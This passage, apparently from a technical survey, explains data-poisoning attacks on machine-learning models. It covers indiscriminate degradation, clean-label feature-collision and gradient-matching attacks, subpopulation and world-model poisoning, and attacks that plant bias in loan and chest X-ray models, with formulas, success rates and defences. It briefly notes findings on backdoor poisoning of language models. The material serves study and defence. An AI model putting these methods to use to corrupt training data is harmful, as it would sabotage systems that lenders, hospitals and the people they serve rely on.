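The email data was by far the easiest to poison. Its classes overlap heavily relative to their spread, and the attacker can place points about a hundred times as far apart as the class averages. In the worked example, that would mean a permitted range of 600 points, wide enough to include the message that scored 548. A low error before the attack did not protect the model. Removing the messages closest to the boundary cut the initial error to 0.2%, but the attack did just as much damage. On the census data, the model made many errors from the start, and the poison added few.

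Seven datasets can show only a correlation, and the researchers' attacks may not be the strongest possible. Still, the pattern is consistent with the theory. When the researchers changed one factor at a time in the data for the digits 1 and 7, the vulnerability also changed gradually.

A model's owner can't do much about how far apart the classes are, but can control regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that the training program adds to the loss. A common version adds (λ/2) · ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the influence formula, this adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so each example, whether poisoned or legitimate, moves the model less. If λ is too high, the model is inaccurate even without an attack.

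Many poisoning studies kept the regularization strength λ fixed. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue that this overstates how vulnerable models are. They let the defender choose λ by measuring performance on a small set of trusted data, and let the attacker plan for that choice. As the amount of poison increased, the defender chose a higher λ, which offset some of the damage. This worked for logistic regression and neural networks, but the benefit depends on the trusted data being free of poison and representative of the real task.

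### Why neural networks are harder to degrade

Attacks that work on linear models often do little to the overall accuracy of neural networks. Lu and colleagues tested several attacks on the full MNIST dataset, again with three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. Flipping labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.52 percentage points, but lowered that of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, by only 0.01. Their own attack, which approximates the two-level problem for neural networks, lowered accuracy by 2.79 and 1.11 points respectively. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Creating the poison for that attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

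Some of this apparent resistance came from weak attacks. A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) presented a stronger method from the same researchers. They first choose harmful parameters by altering a trained model directly, then look for poisoned images that would lead training to those parameters. With the same amount of poison, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points instead of 5.54.

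Restricting the poisoned MNIST images to the range of values in the clean data reduced the accuracy loss from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression, and from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network. The larger figure for ResNet-18 probably also comes from unrestricted images, so it may overstate what an attacker could do with valid ones.

Lu and colleagues also explain why small amounts of poison can't produce just any model. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. To make it settle at a chosen set of harmful parameters, the poison has to balance the pull of the clean data:

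g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned data at the harmful parameters. In logistic regression, the average poisoned example can pull in the necessary direction with a strength of at most about 0.28, however extreme it is. If the clean data pulls the other way with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Models that predict a number by minimising squared error have no such limit if inputs are unbounded, so a single extreme example may be enough, as with the averaging filter.

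For the harmful version of ResNet-18, the researchers estimated that an attacker would need 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. They can prove a minimum of only about a quarter of that for a problem with ten classes. Both figures are far beyond a realistic attack, but they apply only to that one set of parameters. With three poisoned images per 100, the attack did well over half as much damage without reaching those parameters, so a network isn't necessarily safe below the threshold.

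Another part of the explanation may be that neural networks learn features that separate the classes well. Suya and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell trucks from ships using internal features from ResNet-18 at several stages of the network's training, then poisoned the classifier. The longer the network had trained, the better its features separated the two classes and the less damage the poison did. In this experiment the attacker couldn't poison the network that produced the features, which is an important advantage for the defender.

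A model's flexibility probably limits the effect of mislabelled examples too. A linear filter can fit a mislabelled message only by moving its boundary for all mail, while a neural network can bend its boundary around that message and classify most other messages as before. But flexibility also gives an attacker more ways to shape the boundary, which is why Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider regularisation especially important for deep networks.

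A recent experiment suggests that small amounts of poison can sometimes have a larger effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) target a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input is negative for every training example, the neuron contributes nothing and gets no signal that would help it recover. They put a copy of a network into a state that favours such "dead" neurons, then generated images whose gradients matched those of the damaged copy. They added 200 of these images, all with the same digit label, to the 60,000 in MNIST and trained a new network on the shuffled data. After five passes through the data, the new network was about 86% to 88% accurate in most cases, compared with 96% for a clean network.

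This is a large effect for a poisoning rate of 0.33%, but the evidence is preliminary. The researchers ran each version once, on a simple network, and stopped after five passes, by which time some of the poisoned networks had already recovered. With ten times as many images, spread over all ten digits, the network ended close to normal accuracy. A network that stopped recognising one of the ten digits would lose roughly nine or ten points, so the damage may be narrower than the overall figure suggests.

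## Causing errors on chosen inputs while overall accuracy holds

A neural network's flexibility makes it hard to degrade, but also helps an attacker who wants only one error. If the attacker could add a copy of a particular invoice to the training set with the wrong label, a network flexible enough to fit all its training data would learn that label, and almost nothing else would change. One extra error in a test set of 10,000 messages lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

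Lowering a model's overall accuracy takes more poison than causing a single error, because the poison has to outweigh clean examples throughout the data rather than only the few near the chosen input. Lu and colleagues added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones to degrade ResNet-18, but attacks on a single chosen image have often succeeded with one or fewer per 100.

An attacker usually can't plant a mislabelled copy of the target, because anyone checking the labels would notice it. Researchers therefore looked for correctly labelled images that have the same effect on training.

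### Imitating the target's internal features

Engineers often use transfer learning, in which they take a network that someone else trained on a large collection of images and retrain only its last layer on their own data. The other layers convert each image into a list of features, and the last layer draws a straight boundary between the classes in that feature space. Two images that look different to a person can have almost the same features.

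Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to build clean-label poison. The attacker picks a target image t, say a fish, and a base image b from the class the model should mistake it for, say a dog. The attacker then searches for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and β sets the balance. A labeller sees an ordinary dog and labels it "dog", but the image's features are nearly those of the target fish. Fitting the label requires moving the last layer's boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

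Shafahi and colleagues tested such an attack on a classifier trained on 1,800 clean images to distinguish dogs from fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poisoned training image each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Koh and Liang's earlier attack, based on influence functions, succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. However, the conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly.

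When the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned image did not cause the intended error. The early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target, and the poison's features moved back among those of ordinary images in its class. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poisoned images from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It classified planes as frogs in 53% of attempts with random targets, and in 70% when the targets were the planes it classified with the least confidence. The 50 poisoned images amounted to 0.1% of the training set, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images.

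*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes an attack on networks whose details the attacker doesn't know. The method, called convex polytope, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. If a straight boundary has all the poisoned images on one side, the target must be on that side too. A later version, bullseye polytope, places the target's features near the centre of the poisoned images' features.

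### Matching the target's gradient

If the victim trains a network from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to target. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success in this setting. Its method adjusted the poison by repeatedly simulating a few steps of training, which was too slow for large datasets. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that needed much less computation.

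An example's gradient determines which way it pushes the parameters. A mislabelled copy of the target would have a particular gradient, so the attacker makes small changes to P correctly labelled images until their average gradient resembles it:

∇ℓ(t, wrong label) ≈ (1/P) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ)

Δᵢ is the change to image xᵢ, and yᵢ is the image's correct label. Each training step that fits the poisoned images then also pushes the network towards the wrong answer on the target, even though the target never appears in the training data. Gradients vary greatly in size during training, so the method matches only their direction.

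The attacker can match the gradients only on an already trained copy of the network, and the victim's network will pass through different parameters as it trains. Geiping and colleagues proved that training moves the victim's network towards the wrong answer if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, but they could check the alignment only by experiment. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the two gradients stayed aligned on average throughout training, whereas in a clean one they came to point in opposing directions.

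With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 90% of trials. *MetaPoison* succeeded in 42.5%, and matching features instead of gradients succeeded in only 1.25%. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the attack changed 0.05% of the images, shifting each of their pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255. ResNet-18 then misclassified the target 80% of the time. Computing the poison took less than four hours of graphics-processor time.

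The attacker also has to anticipate how the victim trains. Most image-training programs randomly shift, crop and mirror the pictures. On CIFAR-10, poison designed without allowing for these changes succeeded every time if the victim didn't alter the pictures, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim did. Designing the poison to survive the changes raised that rate to 91.25%. A test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the researchers couldn't inspect, was less convincing. In five runs with one target, the wrong label was always among the model's top five answers but came first only once.

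### Poisoning a cluster of similar inputs

Feature collision and gradient matching both require the attacker to know the exact input in advance. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on whole groups of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. The spammer who planted 1,000 messages containing "refund" targeted a group in much the same way.

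To find a suitable group, the attacker collects data similar to the victim's, trains a network on it, and clusters the examples by the network's internal features. The attacker then adds mislabeled examples from one cluster to the victim's training set, which concentrates ordinary label flipping where it has the most effect.

In one experiment, researchers attacked VGG-16, a large image network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They added about one mislabelled image for each clean image in the chosen cluster. The error rate on new images rose by an average of 61.6 points in the five worst-hit clusters, but by only about 1.3 points on all other images. In the worst case, 126 mislabelled images raised a cluster's error rate by 74 points. These were the most successful attacks among 100 clusters, so the effect on a typical cluster would be smaller. When the attacker formed the clusters with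 a different type of network, the error rate in the five worst-hit clusters rose by only about 16 points.

Larger models were generally more vulnerable. A small network trained on the same images lost 32.7 points in its five worst-hit clusters, about half as much as VGG-16. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more boundaries specific to small groups, which would fit the idea that a flexible model can misclassify one group with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

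They also proved a limit on defences for an idealised learner that decides each group's label only from that group's examples. If n examples fall into k groups, an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples to have a better than even chance of changing the model. With 200,000 messages in 100 groups, that is at most 2,000 poisoned messages. The smallest group can't contain more than n/k honest examples, so n/k false labels can cancel them out. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly. Even with two poisoned examples for every clean one, no cluster's accuracy fell to zero. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in census records differed widely in how susceptible they were, even under stronger attacks.

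Similar inputs are also easier to attack together. When Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching against 30 chosen images at once, the attack changed the model's answers on 13.4% of them when they came from one cluster, but on only 7.2% when they were random images of one class. In a similar attack on language models in *PoisonForge* (2026), poison aimed at one task changed the model's answers on that task but shifted its scores on standard tests by no more than one percentage point.

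### How this differs from a backdoor

Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. A backdoor wouldn't work, because the retailer can't put a trigger in the competitor's message. With targeted poisoning, the retailer only has to get poisoned examples into the filter's training data, for instance by emailing people at a company that trains the filter on its own email.

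A backdoor suits attackers who will write the later inputs, because they can put the same trigger in all of them. A subpopulation attack needs no trigger and also affects future inputs, but it causes errors for everyone in the targeted group, so the model's owner could discover it by measuring accuracy for that group separately. Measuring accuracy by group won't reveal a backdoor, even with very small groups, because ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger.

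### How much the results depend on the test

The early success rates came from different networks, datasets and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first recreated the original conditions, with success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for convex polytope. They then changed one condition at a time. The rates fell to 51% and 19% with a standard training method and random changes to the pictures. Both rates fell below 20% on types of network other than the one the attacker used to design the poison.

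Mirroring the target image cut the success of feature collision to 7%. This is a serious weakness if the target is a physical object, such as a suitcase passing a security camera, because the camera will rarely capture it from exactly the angle in the attacker's photograph. Some of the supposedly clean-label images were also visibly distorted, and the cat in one poisoned image was no longer recognisable.

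The researchers also found that when they kept the poisoning rate at 1% but changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed with no consistent pattern, so results at the same rate weren't comparable across dataset sizes. For backdoors in language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

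Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a standard test to allow fair comparisons, with random targets and a limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. The last column is an average over three types of network.

| Method | Only last layer retrained, network known | Only last layer retrained, network unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
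|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

No method was best in every setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch, and gradient matching 32%.

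These averages understate how often poisoning can succeed when the attacker knows what type of network the victim will train. In Geiping and colleagues' own runs of the CIFAR-10 test, poison designed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that network but only 8% against VGG11, a different type. Designing the poison on several types at once raised the rate for VGG11 to 35%. In 2026, *SAGE* reran gradient matching against a type of network the attacker knew and reported success in 75% of trials with the same limit on pixel changes, and in 95–100% with larger changes. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the 75% could easily be off by ten points or more.

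Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that an average success rate also hides large differences between targets. They used gradient matching on 100 photographs of planes, tried all nine wrong classes for each, and repeated every attack on eight networks. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but they succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of photograph and wrong class, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

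To predict which targets are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues measured how consistently networks trained on clean data classify an image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest scores and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. The poison may not have caused some of the successes on easy targets, since clean networks already gave the answer the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations across all ten classes. The difference between hard and easy targets was clearer with less poison. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded on 26% of the hard dog photographs and 66% of the easy ones.

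The measure is less useful for ordinary images than these extremes suggest. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on Tiny ImageNet it showed no consistent relation to success. Studies are also hard to compare because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they still use different datasets and measures.

### Poisoning a world model

Gradient matching also works on models that aren't classifiers, such as world models, which predict what will happen if a robot or other agent takes a certain action. The agent uses the model to simulate several sequences of actions, then carries out the first step of the sequence with the best predicted result. If the model's prediction for one movement is slightly wrong, the agent may choose that movement repeatedly.

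Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked world models that engineers update with new recordings, each containing a situation, an action and the situation that followed. The researchers first searched for a harmful model whose predictions stayed close to the truth but led the agent to plan badly. They then altered the recorded outcomes so that the gradients from training on them would push the real model towards the harmful one. They altered up to 10% of 5,000 recordings and kept the changes about as large as the model's normal prediction errors.

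In a simulation of a running dog, the agent's average score fell 25%, from 637 to 478. The model's average prediction error rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%, so an engineer who checked just the predictions could easily underestimate the damage. Scores fell less in other tasks, from 838 to 806 for a simulated cheetah and from 868 to 775 for a walking humanoid. In two of the twelve tasks, random alterations did more damage than the designed ones.

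Unlike the attacks on single images, this one aimed to make the agent perform worse in general, and its poisoning rate was far higher. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew the model's parameters and could alter its internal representation of the recordings, rather than the raw sensor data. Making the poison harder to detect also reduced its effect. In one task, a detector that looked for unusual sequences flagged 40% of the poisoned sequences and 6% of the clean ones under an aggressive version of the attack. The detector did little better than chance against the stealthier version used in the main experiments, but in that task this version also did less damage than random changes.

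## Creating bias against a group

When a model makes decisions about people, poisoning aimed at a cluster of similar inputs can make it discriminate against a group, such as women or people of one ethnicity. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests two motives. Loan applicants might bias a lender's model in their own favour, or opponents of a government agency might make its model discriminate to discredit the agency.

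### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose a lender tests its model on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and already knows who would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 40 | 60 | |
| Approvals among them | 30 (75%) | 54 (90%) | 0.15 |
| People who would default | 60 | 40 | |
| Approvals among them | 6 (10%) | 8 (20%) | 0.10 |
| All approvals | 36 (36%) | 62 (62%) | 0.26 |

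The statistical parity difference is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 0.62 − 0.36 = 0.26. The equalized odds difference compares people with the same true outcome. It is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the true positive rate (the share of repayers the model approves) and one in the false positive rate (the share of defaulters it approves). Here it is 0.15. Both measures equal 1 for a model that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

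A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the lender's model made no mistakes, its equalized odds difference would be 0, but it would approve 60 people from B and 40 from A, giving a statistical parity difference of 0.20. Calculating the equalized odds difference also requires the true outcomes, which a lender with poisoned records may not have.

### Poisoning a loan model

Suppose the lender trains a new model on its past decisions. It has 1,000 records from each group, and it approved half of the applicants in each. The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats an applicant's features as independent of each other once the outcome is known, and multiplies the evidence from each:

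odds of approval = (approvals ÷ rejections) × (group's share of approvals ÷ group's share of rejections) × odds from other features

With the clean records, the first two factors are both 1, so the model approves anyone whose other features give odds above 1.

An attacker now adds 100 rejections for group A and 100 approvals for group B. The data still contains equal numbers of approvals and rejections, 1,100 of each, so the first factor doesn't change. But A now accounts for 500 of the approvals and 600 of the rejections, so its group factor is 500/600, or 0.83. B's is 600/500, or 1.2. The other features keep their old weights if the planted records have the same mix of incomes, jobs and so on as the genuine records with the same label.

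An applicant from A now needs odds of at least 1.2 (a probability of 54.5%) from the other features, while one from B needs 0.83 (45.5%). The applicant from A therefore needs 1.44 times the odds. The attack changes the decision only for applicants who fall between the old threshold of 50% and their group's new one, so overall accuracy may hardly change.

If the attacker adds k records for each group, the ratio between the two thresholds becomes (1 + k/500)². The ratio is 4 with 500 added records per group and 9 with 1,000.

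### Attacks that search for the most harmful records

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted the earlier attack on support vector machines, which changes a planted example step by step to increase the loss on a validation set. To produce bias instead of general error, they changed the loss:

L = Σ ℓ(member of A, "approve") + λ · Σ ℓ(member of B, "reject")

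The sums run over the validation examples, and λ gives the two groups equal weight. The loss is high when the model rejects people from A and approves people from B, regardless of their true outcomes. The attacker therefore changes the planted records to raise the loss.

The researchers compared an attacker who knew the model and its training data with one who had only similar data and a substitute model. On ten artificial datasets of 2,000 records, both attackers made the model more biased, with a moderate effect on accuracy. The bias grew most where the original data already separated the groups widely. Most of the bias came from favourable decisions for unqualified members of the privileged group.

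They then used COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which includes whether police rearrested each person within two years. Both attacks again increased bias more than they reduced accuracy. But once the planted records exceeded about 20%, the attack based on partial knowledge became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough for an engineer to notice. An ordinary attack on accuracy had much less effect on fairness. Poison designed for logistic regression also biased support vector machines and naive Bayes models, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

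Solans and colleagues based their attack on the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The poisoned loan records in the worked example have a ratio of 0.83, so they would pass the test.

Later in 2020, Mehrabi and colleagues introduced two more attacks. One of them, the influence attack, maximises the sum of the model's ordinary loss and a measure of how closely group membership is associated with being on the favourable side of the decision boundary. The attacker can adjust the weight on the second term to prioritise hurting either accuracy or fairness.

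The anchoring attack is simpler and faster than attacks that need gradients. The attacker picks one approved applicant from the disadvantaged group and adds many near-copies labelled "reject", then picks a rejected applicant from the advantaged group and adds near-copies labelled "approve". This shifts the model's decision boundary around the two applicants, which also changes its predictions for similar applicants. The attacker can pick the two applicants at random or look for ones with many similar neighbours.

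Mehrabi and colleagues tested the influence and anchoring attacks with gender as the protected attribute, on COMPAS, a set of German credit records and a survey of drug use. They added up to one poisoned record for each clean one. The influence attack produced the most bias. It outperformed a version of Solans and colleagues' attack on every dataset, and the anchoring attack outperformed that version in most cases. The comparison wasn't quite direct, because Mehrabi and colleagues took only the loss from the older attack and used it in their own search procedure. Their second fairness measure, "EOD", covers only the gap in true positive rates, so it can be smaller than the equalized odds difference. Both studies present their results as graphs, without tables of exact gaps.

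### A guarantee for naive Bayes

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, proved that an unlimited version of the loan attack makes a naive Bayes model decide by group alone. The attacker plants only rejections for A and approvals for B, and keeps the total numbers of approvals and rejections equal, so the first factor in the odds formula is 1. The attacker also chooses the other features at random, so they gradually stop predicting the label and their factor approaches 1. The group factor grows without limit for B and shrinks towards zero for A. With enough planted records, the model approves everyone from B and nobody from A, and both fairness measures reach 1. The theorem doesn't give the number of planted records needed, which could far exceed the number of clean ones.

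When the attacker can inject only a limited number of records, Chan and Tong replace the random features with those of real people. They train a test model and find people for whom it doesn't yet predict the outcome the attack intends for their group, such as members of A whom the model would approve. They add copies of these records with the opposite label, retrain, and repeat. The method doesn't need gradients, so it also works on decision trees and on nearest-neighbour models, which classify each input by the most similar training examples.

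The table compares the new attack with the version of random anchoring that the researchers tuned for unfairness. The results are for logistic regression at a poisoning rate of 50%, meaning the attacker adds as many records as the clean dataset contains.

| Dataset | Attack | Change in accuracy (points) | Rise in statistical parity difference | Rise in equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
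| German credit | Random anchoring | −6.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| German credit | Chan and Tong | −23.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Drug use | Random anchoring | −14.5 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Drug use | Chan and Tong | −24.4 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | Random anchoring | −13.4 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | Chan and Tong | −28.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The new attack also worked on decision trees, where anchoring had little effect or reduced bias on two of the three datasets. These results don't fit the paper's abstract, which describes injecting "a small fraction" of data while preserving performance. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points across all four types of model, and most lenders would notice a 20-point drop.

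A model this biased usually can't be accurate. A model that decided purely by group would classify only 51% of the COMPAS training records correctly, judging by the share of favourable outcomes in each group. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept a smaller gap, like the one in the loan example.

### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested a more selective attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They trained a neural network to find signs of pneumonia in a public set of 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment, they chose one group of patients by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's "pneumonia" labels to "no finding". They did not change the test labels.

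The network received only the images, not the patients' age or sex. But networks can infer both from an X-ray, so this one could learn to miss pneumonia in one group while still detecting it in others. Deleting the column for a protected attribute therefore doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

Images of patients under 20 made up 6% of the training set. When the researchers changed three quarters of this group's pneumonia labels, under 5% of all the labels, the network missed significantly more pneumonia cases in the group. Overall performance did not change significantly, and neither did the group's AUROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A hospital that relied on AUROC could therefore miss the attack even if it checked each group separately.

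Comparing the groups' rates of missed cases might not reveal the attack either. Patients under 20 started with a lower rate than patients overall, and their rate passed the overall rate only when the researchers had changed between half and three quarters of the labels. If an attacker stopped when the two rates were equal, the model would look fair even though it had become worse for young patients. To detect the change, the hospital would have to compare the model with an earlier, clean one.

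The bias carried over to two much larger X-ray collections, with about 191,000 and 231,000 images. Targeting women or men in the original training data also increased missed cases for the same group in these collections. The researchers couldn't check this for children, who were missing from both. Attacks on one age group often affected neighbouring age groups. For example, changing labels for patients aged 60–80 also led to more missed cases among those aged 40–60.

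In all three types of network tested, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40–60 the least. Women were more vulnerable than men in one type but less vulnerable in the other two. Small groups weren't always easier to attack. Attacks on girls under 20, who made up only 2% of the training images, had no clear effect, but with 137 test images a real effect would be easy to miss.

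Kulkarni and colleagues call the bias "undetectable", which is too strong. A hospital could detect it by measuring missed cases in each group against labels it trusts. Its own validation data might not suffice, because the researchers poisoned that too, and a model that repeats the false labels looks correct when checked against them.

### Whether fair training helps

Some training programs include a fairness constraint and search for the most accurate model whose equalized odds difference on the training data stays below a chosen limit. Because the program measures fairness on the same data that the attacker has poisoned, the constraint is a weaker defence than it may seem.

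Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested logistic regression with and without fairness constraints. Their attacker mainly wanted to reduce accuracy. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker could only choose which real records to add and could not change their features or labels. The table gives results on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute and ten added records for every 100 clean ones. The gap is the equalized odds difference on clean test data.

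| Limit on the gap in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The stricter the fairness constraint, the less accurate and the more biased the model was after the attack. The attack added about 210 records, mostly to the smallest combination of race and outcome, which had roughly 150 of the 2,100 or so clean records (7.2%). An unconstrained model misclassifies nearly all the added records, but its other predictions change little. A constrained model has to equalise error rates that now depend heavily on the added records, and the easiest way to do so may be to make more mistakes on everyone else. In these experiments, the larger racial group lost the most accuracy.

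The test probably exaggerates the danger. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest to classify, which raised accuracy on the clean data from about 67% to 94%. They then gave the removed records to the attacker, and these made up most of the attacker's pool. In practice the training data would already contain such cases, so adding more would change the model less. The researchers removed only 10% of the records from a larger census dataset, and there the same attack lowered the accuracy of the model with a limit of 0.01 only from 93.8% to 92.2% and raised its gap from 0.04 to 0.07.

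Constraints can also help when the errors are random. When Chang and colleagues added COMPAS records with randomly flipped labels, the unconstrained model had a gap of 0.23 and the constrained ones had gaps of 0.07 to 0.10. But on the census data, random flips raised the gap to 0.24 under the two strictest constraints, while the unconstrained model's gap was 0.08. Fairness constraints are therefore not a dependable defence against poisoning, and strict ones can make an attack easier.

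### Limits on any training method

A better training method can't remove the problem completely. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, considered an attacker who knows everything and can replace a randomly selected share α of the records. They proved that, for some learning problems, this attacker has at least an even chance of making any method choose a model that is as accurate as possible but unnecessarily biased. Its statistical parity difference exceeds that of an equally accurate alternative by at least

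α / 2p

where p is the smaller group's share of the population (the gap can't exceed 1). If α is 1% and the groups are the same size, the extra gap is one percentage point. If the smaller group is only 5% of the population, it is ten points. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show that typical datasets are this vulnerable. But Konstantinov and Lampert also found training methods whose worst-case bias grows at the same rate, so the dependence on group size isn't just a product of a pessimistic proof.

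Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reached a more hopeful result by letting the model make some decisions at random. An attacker who controls a fraction α of the training data can shift the apparent approval rate of a group that makes up a fraction p of applicants by at most α/((1 − α)p + α). With α at 1% and p at 5%, that is about 17 percentage points. Without randomisation, a lender that wants equal approval rates on the poisoned data might have to switch to a very different and much less accurate rule. With randomisation, it can keep the good rule and override about 17% of decisions in the small group, which is less than 1% of all decisions.

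For statistical parity, the loss of accuracy is therefore at most proportional to α. If the lender wants equal true positive rates instead, the loss can grow with the square root of α, which is 10% when α is 1%, before constant factors. For equalized odds, which Chang and colleagues used, randomisation doesn't solve the problem, and even a small α can cause a large loss in the worst case. These results cover only the accuracy lost by satisfying a fairness constraint on the poisoned data, and a model that satisfies it may still be biased against real applicants.

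### Telling deliberate bias from bias already in the data

If a prejudiced loan officer had made the 200 extra decisions in the loan example, the lender's file would be identical to the one the attacker produced. An investigator could not determine from statistical tests on the file whether an officer or an attacker was responsible, and would need other evidence, such as logs of who added the records and when.

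Some attacks leave traces. Anchoring produces many near-copies of two records, which ordinary prejudice would be unlikely to do. It would also be suspicious if most of the biased records came from a few accounts or first appeared in one version of the dataset, since prejudice in lending or medicine tends to build up over years and across many sources. But an attacker can avoid duplicates by basing each record on a different real person, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, and can spread the records over time.

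Checking labels can show that a group's data is wrong, though not why. A hospital could ask radiologists to re-read a random sample of X-rays from each group without seeing the existing labels. If they disagreed with 3% of the labels for most groups but 30% for one, the hospital would know not to train on that group's labels, but it couldn't conclude that somebody had poisoned the data. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that doctors often disagree, that clinical prejudice affects diagnoses, and that X-ray labeling software makes systematic mistakes. The hospital would have to correct the labels whatever the cause.

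Lenders have a harder time because they can't check every outcome. When a bank rejects an applicant, nobody knows whether that person would have repaid, and the rejection looks the same whether it came from an attacker, a prejudiced officer or a careful one. The bank could learn more by approving some applicants it would normally reject, but this takes time and costs money.

The proof by Konstantinov and Lampert shows that poisoning can even hide which group the honest data favours. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, 100 of them false, and must choose between two rules that don't look at an applicant's group. One approves seasonal workers and rejects freelancers, and the other does the opposite. Both treat everyone else the same way. The honest records could look like either of these:

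| | 50 seasonal workers | 50 freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | From A, repaid | From B, defaulted |
| Possibility 2 | From B, defaulted | From A, repaid |

Whichever is true, the attacker adds the 100 records from the other row. The lender then has the same 200 records in both cases and can't tell which half is genuine, so any method that picks the right rule in one case picks the wrong one in the other. The wrong rule rejects the people from A who would repay and approves the people from B who would default. If A is 5% of genuine applicants and the lender already approves B more often, the wrong rule widens the statistical parity difference by about 10.6 points. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help, because the attacker would still control 1% of it.

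This impossibility holds only while the lender has a single dataset of unknown quality. If the lender could confirm with an employer and a bank that even one of the seasonal workers was real, it would know which rule to use.

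## Poisoning language models in pretraining and fine-tuning

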